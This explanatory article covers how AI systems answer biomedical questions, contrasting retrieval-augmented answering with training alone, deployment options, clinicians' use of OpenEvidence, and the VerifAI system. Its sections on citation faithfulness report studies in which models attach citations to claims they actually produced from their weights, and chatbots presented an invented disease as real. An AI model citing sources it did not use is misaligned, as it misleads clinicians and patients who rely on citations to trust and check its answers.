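# Checkable sources and in-house models for AI answers in biomedicine

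## How AI systems answer biomedical questions, and where they run

An AI system for biomedical questions takes a question in ordinary language and writes an answer in prose, usually within seconds. Researchers use such systems to survey a literature, clinicians to choose a drug or a dose, and patients to make sense of a diagnosis. Nearly all of these systems contain a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on text and answers by predicting the next piece of text. The systems differ in what material the model works from, which determines whether a reader can trace an answer back to a publication. They also differ in who owns the computers they run on, and therefore in who else can see the question.

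### Answering from training alone

A developer trains the program by running a very large body of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve its predictions of the next token. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The weights stay fixed after training. To answer a question, the program computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

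Bašaragin, Ljajić and colleagues (2024), in *How do you know that?*, asked several models whether leisure-time physical activity in early pregnancy protects against pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition marked by high blood pressure. A large model's training text probably contains research abstracts on the subject, along with patient leaflets, textbook chapters and forum posts. After training, these texts remain only as many small adjustments to the model's weights, mixed in with the adjustments from everything else. An LLM has no index linking words to documents, as a search engine does, which is why Bašaragin and colleagues describe giving references from training alone as a hard technical problem.

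The answer may well be correct, but its style won't show whether it is, because the same procedure produces true and false sentences. Content that is false, or that has no basis in the material the model was given, is usually called hallucination. Asking the model for a reference only partly helps, since it can also generate the author names, journal and year by prediction. The weights also contain no information about a trial that appeared after the developer collected the training text, however important the trial is.

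### Answering from retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) runs a search before the model answers. For the pre-eclampsia question, a search program compares the question with an index of documents and returns the ten abstracts that match it most closely. The system then gives the model the question and the abstracts, each with its identifying number, and instructs it to answer from the abstracts and put the relevant number next to each statement. The model still predicts text as it did before, but its input now contains the findings of ten studies, so a likely continuation restates them.

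With this input, GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, described the evidence as inconclusive. Its answer cited a Danish cohort study in which up to 270 minutes of activity a week had no significant association with pre-eclampsia, but more than 270 minutes was associated with a higher risk of the severe form. It also cited a study from Amsterdam that found no difference, and one from the New Haven area in which women who exercised regularly had a lower risk. Each finding was followed by a numbered reference to the article.

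A much smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, also received abstracts and a request for references. It answered "No" without references. Someone who reads only that answer cannot tell that the New Haven study suggested otherwise. So retrieval does not guarantee an answer with sources. The search has to find the right papers, and the model has to use them and mark which paper each statement came from.

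With RAG, an operator can add last week's papers to the index without retraining the model. The model's weights still supply the wording of the answer, and they can also supply facts that appear in none of the retrieved documents, so a reader cannot assume that every sentence comes from the search results.

### PubMed, abstracts and full papers

Most of these systems draw on PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, which the US National Library of Medicine maintains. A PubMed record gives an article's title, authors, journal and date, and usually its abstract, the summary at the start of the paper. Each record has a number, called a PMID. Typing 19055653 into PubMed's search box, for example, brings up the record for the Danish study above. The digits carry no information about the article, so a PMID with one wrong digit will often lead to an unrelated paper.

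The library also offers the records for download, so other organisations can build their own search index. Bašaragin and colleagues worked with 36,797,469 records, of which 11,308,679 (about 31%) had no abstract. Many of these come from before the digital era, from journals that charge for access, or from journals that do not require abstracts. The team left these records out of their index. A system built this way cannot cite those articles, even though each has a valid PMID.

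An abstract is only a few hundred words long. The full paper contains what an expert would want to judge the result: how the researchers chose and measured their subjects, whom they excluded, the complete tables, and their own account of the study's weaknesses. The full text of some articles is free in PubMed Central, a separate archive with its own numbering. For example, *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence System to Optimize Clinician Review* (Chi, Chi and colleagues, 2021), which tested a patient-record sorting tool with 12 gastroenterology physicians and fellows, has the PMID 34297075 in PubMed and the identifier PMC8303101 in PubMed Central. Many other articles are behind a publisher's paywall, and a system can use their full text only under a licence.

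OpenEvidence, an American company whose question-answering platform of the same name is popular with doctors, has such a licence. According to the American Medical Association's article *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, the company's agreement with the JAMA Network covers the full text of JAMA, JAMA Network Open and 11 specialty journals. Two systems can therefore cite the same paper even if one had access to the full text and the other only to the summary.

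### Five ways to run a system

An LLM runs wherever someone loads its weights onto suitable processors. Many developers keep their weights private and offer a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers and which customers reach over the internet, often through a programming interface (API). Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone with the hardware can download and run. Several other arrangements fall between using a free website and running a model on a hospital's own computers.

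| Arrangement | Who sees the question | Who holds the weights | Who can change or stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot or app | The provider | The provider | The provider, at any time |
| Hosted model under contract | The provider, within the contract's limits | The provider | The provider, within the contract's notice terms |
| Private space in a commercial cloud | The customer; the cloud company controls the machines | The customer, for an open-weight model; otherwise the developer or the cloud company | The customer chooses the version of an open-weight model; the cloud company can withdraw the machines |
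| Cloud under domestic control | The customer; a domestic operator controls the machines | As in a commercial cloud | The customer and the domestic operator; foreign suppliers can withhold hardware or updates |
| Own hardware | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation |

Users of a public chatbot or app accept the provider's terms themselves, and their employers are usually not party to them. OpenEvidence, a free app for verified physicians, reached American doctors this way. The Miami Herald reports that advertising, much of it from drug companies, appears on 5% of physicians' questions by the company's count. It also reports that the company has relied on "shadow AI", the use of AI tools by staff without their employer's knowledge or oversight. A provider can also leave a market. OpenEvidence ended access in the United Kingdom and the European Union in April 2026, and Telecare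 Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* quotes the company as citing regulatory uncertainty over the treatment of AI systems.

Under a contract, questions still go to the provider's computers, but the provider typically agrees to limit how long it stores them, not to train on them, and to give notice before it retires a version of the model. Many hospitals are moving toward such contracts. Spichak, a correspondent for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, writes that they are rolling out assistants for physicians built on general-purpose LLMs. The same product can also move from one arrangement to another. According to the Miami Herald, some health systems are now working to bring OpenEvidence into the institution.

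In a private space in a commercial cloud, the organisation rents computers that the cloud company isolates from its other customers. If the organisation runs an open-weight model there, the model's developer never receives the question and cannot alter the model. Encryption and contract terms restrict what the cloud company's staff can read, but the company owns the machines, and ordinary processing requires the data to be readable at some point. Cloud companies also sell access to closed models inside such a space, but the customer does not receive the weights.

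A cloud under domestic control is technically much like any other cloud, but a company or public body in the organisation's own country runs the data centre, so domestic law governs the people with access to the machines. How much difference this makes depends on what the operator buys from abroad. For example, an operator that runs a foreign company's cloud software still needs that company's updates.

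An organisation that runs a model in-house buys or leases the processors, downloads the weights and keeps the logs. The hardware can be modest for a small model. Bašaragin and colleagues adapted a model with 7 billion parameters to answer with references in about 32 hours on a single data-centre graphics processor. Running only the model in-house can still disclose the question, because a system that sends every search to PubMed's public website reveals the search terms, which are often most of the question. Full in-house deployment therefore means keeping the model, the search index and the logs on computers the organisation controls.

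### How much clinicians use them

On October 15, 2026, JAMA published the first large study of how clinicians use such a platform. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues studied 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, who sent OpenEvidence about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). The number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period. Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026) reports that monthly questions per active user rose from 18 to nearly 40. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants averaged 44.5 questions, compared with 37.1 for physicians.

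The company estimates that 40% of US doctors use the platform daily, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. If physicians make up the same share of monthly users as of all users, about 410,000 of them, or around 40% of US doctors, were active over the whole month of June 2026. That is still a remarkable number for a tool that almost nobody used two and a half years earlier, and it doesn't include clinicians' use of general chatbots.

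The researchers used an LLM to sort questions by purpose. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of them and diagnosis for 13.9%, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The largest category among physicians' questions was treatment and management, at 33.1%, while drug information accounted for 14.1%. Jeannot (2026) notes in *OpenEvidence*, however, that most published evaluations of medical AI test diagnosis or examination questions, so how accurately these tools choose a treatment or dose remains largely unknown.

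Physicians also ask about fields other than their own. The share of such questions ranged from 35% to 88% depending on the specialty, and was highest in emergency medicine. The 88% probably overstates how often emergency physicians ask about problems outside their usual work, since they routinely treat conditions that belong to other specialties, and a question about chest pain may well count as cardiology. Nonalgorithmic observes that a consultation helps most when a question is outside the clinician's field, which is also when the clinician is least able to recognise a wrong answer. Relative to their share of the workforce, physicians within ten years of graduation had the highest use.

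Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the study, which was federally funded. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network, which published it, licenses its content to the company. These ties matter more for the sorting of questions into categories than for the counts of users and questions, because sorting involves more judgement. They would matter most for a finding about quality, but Patel and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients fared better. OpenEvidence attaches sources to its answers, but as the editorial accompanying the study warned, a citation does not prove that the system has read the source correctly.

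### The two demands

In the introduction to a July 2024 paper, Bašaragin and colleagues from the Institute for AI of Serbia and the German pharmaceutical company Bayer set out two requirements for AI systems in biomedicine.

The first is for answers with references. The authors argue that LLMs write coherent, confident text, but that the information in it may be neither correct nor verifiable, and that scientists have been reluctant to use the models for that reason. They propose a reference for each statement, here a PMID, so that the user can open the source and verify the answer. A list of further reading at the end is not enough, because in the pre-eclampsia answer, for example, the reader needs to see which study found the higher risk and which found the lower.

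The second is for control over the system. They write that concerns about privacy, sovereignty and security often call for systems in which "all components are controllable (e.g. deployed in-house)", so that the organisation does not have to rely on another company's API. Sovereignty here means that no foreign state or company can read the data, or alter or stop the service. The authors single out secret data, and in drug research the question itself can be secret. A chemist who asks whether a class of compound damages the liver tells the provider something about what their employer is developing, even without naming a patient or product.

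A system can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. OpenEvidence links its answers to sources, but every question goes to the company's service. If a hospital instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it without a search index, a doctor's question about pre-eclampsia stays in the hospital, but the answer comes without sources the doctor can look up.

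## Why an answer in medicine should come with sources that can be checked

The hospital's own model may well answer the pre-eclampsia question correctly, but without a reference, the doctor can confirm the answer only by searching the literature, which is the work the doctor hoped to avoid. A reference can save most of that work, but references fail in several ways, and an answer can be wrong even when nothing is wrong with its references.

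### Reliability, verifiability, attribution and faithfulness

A system's reliability is how often it correctly answers the questions people ask it. Researchers estimate it for the system as a whole by grading a large number of answers. Verifiability applies to individual claims. A claim is verifiable if a reader can confirm, with reasonable effort, that a source independent of the system supports it.

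Attribution means naming a source for a claim, and faithfulness means that the system drew the claim from the source it names. Support is a separate relation, which holds when the source's content establishes the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simple test for support, which is whether an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. (The paper calls a statement attributable only if it passes this test, which is stricter than the usage here.) The test needs a complete statement, because nobody can check "the dose is 5 mg" against a paper without knowing the drug, the condition and the patient.

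Four cases show how these properties come apart.

| Answer | True? | Names a source? | Source supports it? | Drawn from that source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with no source | Yes | No | – | – |
| False, but an accurate report of a flawed paper | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct, with an irrelevant citation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Correct, with a supporting citation attached afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

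Correct answers without sources are common. Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026), in *Trust, truth and transparency*, put six typical questions from surgical patients to nine chatbots in August 2025. Four of the nine, including ChatGPT-5, gave no references unless the question asked for them. An unreferenced list of the signs of appendicitis may be right, and if so it counts towards the system's reliability. A reader can check that list quickly on any large hospital's website, but checking an unreferenced answer about an unusual drug interaction could take an hour.

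An answer can report its source accurately and still be false. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in 2024 in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted without peer review. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot soon called it a relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. If a system retrieved one of the preprints, summarised it correctly and cited it, the answer would pass the "According to P" test even though the disease does not exist. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the quality of the source out of their framework, to be assessed by separate measures.

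A reader who opened the right preprint would have found the sentence "This entire paper is made up", but some scientists still cited the preprints in their own work. An ordinary flawed trial includes no such statement, so a reader needs training to see what is wrong with it.

An AI answer can be correct but cite an irrelevant source. *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes an answer in which GPT-4 with web search recommended 360 joules, the standard dose, for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction only. The cited source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and need less energy. A careful reader who opens it can neither confirm the dose nor rule it out.

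In another answer, the same system stated that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, and cited a study that had concluded the opposite. This is worse scholarship than citing a study that supports only part of a claim, but it is more useful to a reader who checks the source, because the error is obvious at once. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes AttrScore, a tool that has one label for contradictory citations and another, "extrapolatory", for claims that go beyond their source.

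The hardest case to detect is when a cited document supports the answer but the model did not take the answer from it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that states this. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then picked a document that agreed. The reader sees the same text either way.

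### Does it matter if the citation came afterwards?

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, which its developer trained specifically to answer from documents. They took short phrases for which the model had cited one document, pasted them into another, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document for the same phrase 57% of the time when it had previously judged that document relevant but not cited it, and 12% of the time when the document was chosen at random.

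Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model and added a control without the pasted words. Citations moved to the doctored passage for 9% to 15% of claims on questions about Wikipedia content, and for 3% on web content. The control also undermined the 55% that Wallat and colleagues had reported for documents the model already cited for something else, because the model cited all such documents even without the pasted words. The difference between 57% and roughly 14% is harder to interpret, because the model, the length of the pasted phrase and the scoring all changed. A citation that follows pasted words shows that the model matches wording when it cites, but not where the answer came from, since the original supporting passage was still available.

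*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, November 2026) reported a more direct test. The researchers changed a date throughout the retrieved passages to a false one and asked the question again. If a model now gave the false date, it must have taken it from the passages, and if it gave the original date, it must have produced it from its weights. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from the weights. The rate was lower when the false date was more plausible, at 4.6% and 8.5% for the two models tested with dates only two to five years off. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from the weights still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

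van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, offer a partial explanation. They swapped internal values between two runs of Llama-3.1-8B, one with a relevant document and one with an irrelevant document, to find out which parts of the model controlled citing. The decision to cite relied heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document, and it seemed to run alongside the production of the answer rather than follow from it. Apart from Command R+, all the models in these studies are small by the standards of 2026, and none of the studies used medical questions, so the percentages say little about a current clinical tool.

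Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage lacks confirmatory power if it agrees with a claim but did not produce it. This seems too strong for medicine. If a sound trial found that a drug lowers blood pressure, the trial is evidence for that claim whatever led the model to cite it, and a doctor can check the claim by reading the paper. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish corroborative sources, which support the output, from contributive sources, which influenced the model in producing it. The doctor needs a corroborative source, while a developer trying to find out why the system gave a wrong dose needs a contributive one.

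Adding citations after an answer is written may even improve how well they support it. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared systems that add citations afterwards with systems that write them along with the text. Across four datasets, people judged that the cited evidence backed every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, and in 69% of the others. The paper recommends adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that an explanation produced after the output can help clinicians justify a decision, even if it only approximates how the system reached that output.

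A system that looks for a document to match its answer tends to find papers that agree, and the reader never sees the ones that disagree. Faithfulness also matters to readers who do not open the source, because a citation should reassure them only if answers with citations really do come from the literature. The risk of a misleading citation is greatest where medical advice has changed. A model may have learned an old dose from thousands of documents, retrieve the new guideline, and then give the old dose while citing the new guideline.

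Complete faithfulness to sources is not ideal either, because a perfectly faithful system would have repeated bixonimania. A doctor would probably want the kind of answer that Abbas and colleagues got in about a quarter of the cases they recorded for their largest model. Those answers gave both the altered date and the date from the model's training, and included a warning that the source appeared to be wrong.

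### The argument for sources, premise by premise

The case for references that Bašaragin and colleagues sketch, and that Stanford HAI makes at more length, can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Errors in medical answers can cause serious harm.
2. Even good systems still make some errors.
3. Readers cannot detect these errors from the text of the answer.
4. A source lets a reader detect them for less than the cost of researching the question afresh.
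5. Therefore, answers should carry sources.

AI health advice can do harm. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes a ChatGPT user who went to hospital with bromide poisoning after following advice on how to eat less salt. To measure how often AI advice could do harm, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 cases for *First, do NOHARM*, based on real requests from primary care doctors for a specialist's opinion. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. The team then tested 20 notable models and four clinical tools. Following their advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing carried that potential in 37% of cases, so withholding imperfect advice is not a safe default.

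Checkable sources are less help with omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, which made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the same study. An answer can leave out an urgent referral even if every sentence in it has a sound source. A reader might notice the omission if the source is a guideline that lists the referral next to the cited advice, but not if it is a single trial. Many of the omissions in the study concerned counselling and follow-up, and some may be artefacts of strict marking, because the grading program often counted an implied action as missing. Omissions should make up a smaller share of the errors when the question is a narrow one about a dose.

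The second premise is true today, though it may become less important. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess, as students do in exams, because most tests reward a lucky guess and penalise an admission of uncertainty. Developers can change how they score their models, so on this argument the present error rate need not be permanent. But the best system that Wu and colleagues tested still had a potential for severe harm in about one case in 35. All the models also did worse when physicians changed case details that should not have affected the advice.

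The third premise is stronger for some readers than for others. A cardiologist will often notice a wrong dose of a drug they prescribe every week, but a patient usually won't. A doctor asking about another specialty, as physicians on OpenEvidence often do, usually won't either. A later section covers experiments on how readers behave in practice.

The third premise might not hold if the system could signal which of its answers are doubtful, because readers would then not need sources to find the errors. One method is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that consistent errors can escape this method. It catches guesses better than errors the model has learned, since a model that learned an outdated dose will probably give that dose every time.

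Most of the practical difficulty lies in the fourth premise, which holds only if the source exists and the reader can get it, easily find the relevant passage, and judge it. How often cited papers exist has to be measured. If all these conditions hold, the reader can catch a claim that misreports its source or has none, but can't easily catch a one-sided selection of sources. The pre-eclampsia answer cited three studies that pointed in different directions. If it had cited only the one from the New Haven area and concluded that exercise is associated with a lower risk, a reader who checked the reference would have found that it supported the claim, and would have discovered the Danish study only through a fresh search.

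The argument supports using sources to protect against invented and misreported claims, which is a narrower conclusion than its supporters sometimes suggest. Incomplete or selective answers need some other protection, such as a second system that looks for what is missing, or a clinician who knows the field.

### Is measured accuracy enough?

The most serious objection to requiring sources comes from doctors' use of treatments they cannot explain. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors have always relied on such treatments. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done great damage. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning,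 until trials showed that theory was false. London concluded that medicine should judge an AI system by carefully testing its accuracy against the alternatives, and that a general preference for systems people can understand would lead to more deaths if those systems were less accurate.

The same reasoning seems to apply to references. A patient should prefer a system that gives the right answer 99.9% of the time to a better-documented one that is right 97% of the time.

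A common argument for sources is that average accuracy does not show whether a particular answer is right. This is true but not sufficient, because psychiatrists prescribe lithium even though trials do not show whether it will help a particular patient. Psychiatrists usually have no quick way to find out in advance, but the reader of an answer often does, because the evidence is already in print and a reference leads to it. When a quick check exists and the stakes are high, relying on average accuracy alone wastes available information.

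London's examples are also compatible with the demand for sources, since a doctor who cannot explain how lithium works can still cite the trials that show it does. He was writing about demands to explain a system's inner workings, mainly for diagnostic and predictive systems. When a program classifies a photograph of a retina, no publication contains the answer for that patient. A reference leaves the model as opaque as before but points to evidence about the world, often the kind of trial that London wants medicine to rely on.

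London would restrict each system to the tasks researchers have validated it for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. This is workable for a retinal scanner, but a system that answers any biomedical question has no such list of tasks, and its score on one set of questions may not show how well it answers others. By London's standard, most open-ended questions fall outside the validated range, so the reader has little except the sources to judge those answers by.

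*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the objection differently, by noting that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate ones they can't. If so, they would make less use of the more accurate systems. But AI tools have spread rapidly among clinicians, which suggests that many do not insist on understanding a tool before they use it.

The objection is partly right. Providing sources does not replace measuring accuracy, and an organisation should not accept many more errors to get them. Whether it has to accept more errors at all is an empirical question, which the comparisons in a later section address.

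### Answers that no single paper contains

Many clinical questions have no paper that answers them. A doctor may ask whether a patient with poor kidney function, who already takes two other drugs, can safely start a third. One source gives the dose for poor kidney function, and another describes an interaction between two of the drugs. Nobody has studied the combination, so any answer is an inference from those sources.

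Rashkin and colleagues allow for simple inferences from a source. In their example, a source gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the system states that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The source does not contain that number, but a reader who can add, and who knows that these three films make up the trilogy, can confirm it. Medical inferences are rarely this simple. Going from two drug studies to one patient requires judgements about dose, age and mechanism on which experts might differ, and background knowledge that the reader may lack.

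Models have also had difficulty citing the right combination of documents. Van Dort and Heuss tested Llama-3.1-8B on 6,808 general-knowledge questions that each require several documents. It answered about 55% correctly but cited all the required documents, and no others, in only 0.1% of cases. They suspect the 0.1% figure is an undercount, since the model sometimes named a document in words instead of using the required marker. Current models should do far better.

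Negative statements are even harder to support with a source. "No trial has compared these two drugs" may be true and important yet appear in no paper. The best available support is a record of the search, including the database, the search terms and the date. A recent systematic review, in which researchers collect and assess all the studies on a question, can serve as a single source for some of these claims.

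A system should cite a source for each factual step in its answer and mark the final inference as its own. The reader can then check the steps quickly and concentrate on the inference, which they have to judge for themselves, as they would a colleague's advice. Limiting systems to questions that a single paper answers would exclude many of the questions doctors most need help with.

### What checking costs

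Even if sources make checking cheap, a reader may have hundreds of answers to check. Suppose that a hospital department receives 1,000 answers, that 4% contain a harmful error, that opening and reading the source takes three minutes, and that this catches 70% of the errors. These numbers are illustrative. Checking everything takes 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours. Of the 40 errors, readers catch 28 and miss 12, so each one they catch costs about 107 minutes. In general, with an error rate *p*, a share *c* of errors caught and *t* minutes per check:

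time per error caught = *t* / (*p* × *c*)

Most departments would probably consider 107 minutes well spent to prevent serious harm. Without references, checking the same 1,000 answers would take 500 hours if each question took half an hour to research afresh. Even if this caught all 40 errors, it would take 12.5 hours per error.

Now suppose the system improves until only 0.4% of answers contain a harmful error. Checking still takes 50 hours but catches fewer than three errors, or about one every 18 hours. As the system becomes more reliable, checking its answers one by one catches fewer errors per hour, and it becomes harder to stay attentive through hundreds of correct answers. Wu and colleagues describe continuous, case-by-case human oversight as neither scalable nor cognitively sustainable.

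The obvious response is to check only the riskiest answers. Suppose the department can identify the riskiest fifth, and that this fifth contains 80% of the harmful errors.

| Harmful errors | Answers checked | Hours | Errors caught | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | All 1,000 | 50 | 28 | 107 minutes |
| 4% | Riskiest 200 | 10 | 22.4 | 27 minutes |
| 0.4% | All 1,000 | 50 | 2.8 | 18 hours |
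| 0.4% | Riskiest 200 | 10 | 2.2 | 4.5 hours |

Checking the other 800 answers would take another 40 hours and, at the 4% rate, catch 5.6 errors, or about one every seven hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm those errors could do. If the department would spend up to ten hours of staff time to prevent one harmful error, it should check any answer with more than about a 0.7% chance, or one in 140, of containing one. It should presumably spend much more time to prevent an error that could kill, which would lower the threshold.

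Two of the assumptions are generous. The first calculation ignores irrelevant citations on correct answers. If 10% of the 960 answers without a harmful error had a citation that failed to support them, readers would have to research 96 questions from scratch. At half an hour each, that adds 48 hours and roughly doubles the time per error caught, to three and a half hours. The 70% catch rate is also too high for advice on managing a patient if most severe errors are omissions. If omissions make up 80% of the errors and checking sources reveals none of them, the department catches 5.6 errors instead of 28, at about nine hours each.

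All this depends on knowing which answers are risky. You can usually judge the stakes from the question. For example, a dose for a child deserves a check more than a definition does. Answers on specialised topics deserve a check too. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 studies of chatbots for patients, found good performance on general topics and weaker performance on specialised ones, although the studies used models that are now old. The system's own confidence is a poorer guide, for the reason given above. A department that checks only doubtful-looking answers will miss its system's consistent errors, so it should also check a small random sample.

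Software can do part of the checking. Stanford HAI reports that when an adapted GPT-4 was used to judge whether sources supported medical statements, its judgments matched the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. A program can compare every citation with its source with little effort and pass the doubtful ones to a person. But such programs vary in reliability. Abbas and colleagues tried one that tests whether a passage implies a statement. It did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from the answering model's weights, even though the passages cited for those claims gave a different date.

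## How a system writes and checks an answer with references

VerifAI, an open-source system for biomedical questions, includes a checking program of this kind. The Serbian and Bayer researchers who set out the two demands developed it, and an organisation can run the whole system on its own computers. Bayer uses a customised version to search its internal regulatory documents. *VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among a search program, a language model that writes the answer with a PMID after each claim, and a much smaller model that compares each claim with the abstract it cites.

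### Finding the abstracts

The index holds every PubMed abstract up to February 2024, about 25.5 million in total. VerifAI searches it in two ways. The first is a keyword search, which scores each abstract by how often the words of the question occur in it. Rare words count for more, so "pre-eclampsia" affects the score much more than "early".

The other search matches texts by meaning. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The program turns the question into a list too and looks for the abstracts with the closest lists. It can match a question about "physical activity in early pregnancy" to a paper about "exercise in the first trimester", even though the two phrases share only the word "in".

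Searching this many documents by meaning took an average of 30 seconds with the full embeddings. The team cut this to about a quarter of a second by searching a compressed copy with less precise numbers and using the full embeddings only to rescore the best results. The embedding model also accepts at most 512 tokens, while a title and abstract together averaged 650. The team split texts over the limit at the end of a sentence and indexed the pieces separately.

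The two searches score on different scales, so the program divides each score by the highest score in the same search. It then combines them:

combined score = 0.7 × keyword score + 0.3 × meaning score

If an abstract's keyword score is 60% of the highest and its meaning score is 90% of the highest, its combined score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. If the two scores were swapped, it would be 0.81, because matching words count for more. The ten abstracts with the highest combined scores go to the writing model. The best match in each search always scores 1, however poor it is, so the system cannot tell from these scores when PubMed has nothing useful on a question, and it sends the model ten abstracts anyway.

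Košprdić and colleagues tested the search on BioASQ, a collection of 5,049 biomedical questions for which experts listed the relevant PubMed articles. Precision is the share of retrieved articles that are on the experts' list, here adjusted for questions with short lists. VerifAI reached 30.8%, and PubMed's own search reached 12.0% at best. Most of the improvement came from better keyword ranking, since the keyword search alone reached 28.7% and the search by meaning alone reached 14.4%. Keyword weights of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 all gave 30.8%, and the team chose the lowest of these to give matches in meaning more weight.

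A precision of 30.8% probably understates how useful the results are, because an article that answers the question but is missing from the experts' list counts as an error. When Bašaragin and colleagues judged the retrieved abstracts themselves, for ten questions from another collection, they found half of the abstracts relevant, but those questions were easier because many came from the titles of PubMed articles. The 12% for PubMed is a poor guide to what a medical librarian would find, because people who use PubMed usually try some keywords and then refine them.

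### Writing the answer

The system writes its answers with Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. It is a newer version of the small model that answered the pre-eclampsia question with only "No". To teach it to cite, the team collected 9,075 questions, retrieved ten abstracts for each, and had GPT-4 Turbo write an answer with a PMID after each statement. They trained Mistral on four fifths of these answers and kept 908 questions for testing.

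Before this training, 18.2% of the model's answers to the test questions had no references, even though they used information from the abstracts. Afterwards, this fell to 0.6%, or five answers, and all five were statements that the abstracts did not answer the question. The share of answers that failed to cite the most relevant abstract fell from 22.5% to 1.2%.

The number of invented PMIDs, those that belonged to none of the ten abstracts, fell from 26 to 3. Invented PMIDs differed from a real one by one or two digits. In the three remaining cases, the model had described the right abstract but miscopied its number. If the miscopied number belongs to another paper, the answer cites the wrong paper, which can waste more of the reader's time than a dead link.

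The same training had a worse effect on Mistral v0.1, whose invented PMIDs rose from 11 to 79, partly because the untrained v0.1 gave no references in 58% of its answers and so had fewer chances to get one wrong. Bašaragin and colleagues suggested numbering the abstracts from 1 to 10 during training. The model would then copy only a short number, which ordinary software could replace with the PMID. Software can also reject any PMID that is not among the ten. Either measure should prevent a system that answers from retrieved documents from showing an invented PMID.

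These tests check only the form of the references, so a model could pass them and still cite the wrong abstract for every claim. The team also read ten answers to see what share of the relevant abstracts they cited. The share was 62% before training and 67% after, but ten answers are too few to show a difference.

### Comparing each claim with its abstract

VerifAI checks each claim against its cited abstract using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, conflicts with it, or does neither. It labels each pair "support", "contradict" or "no evidence".

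The abstract of the Danish study of exercise and pre-eclampsia supports the claim that more than 270 minutes of activity a week is associated with a higher risk of the severe form, and contradicts the claim that it is associated with a lower risk. For the claim that exercise prevents diabetes in pregnancy, the right label is "no evidence", even if other studies show that it does. Because the program assesses only how two texts relate, it doesn't need most of the medical knowledge that a large model stores, but it also cannot detect when a source is wrong, as the bixonimania preprints were.

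The checking model is a version of DeBERTa, a small model that sorts text into categories and does not write. The team trained it on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims that experts wrote and labelled against abstracts. On 122 claims set aside for testing, it was right 89% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-4 and 80% each for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

The difference between 89% and 81% is only nine claims, so luck may explain some of it. DeBERTa had also trained on nearly a thousand examples of the same kind, while GPT-4 had only an instruction. The team also trained eight versions of the checker and used their scores on these claims to help choose one, which tends to inflate the chosen version's score. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that a small checker that runs in-house could at least match a leading model of that time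 on claims like those it was trained on.

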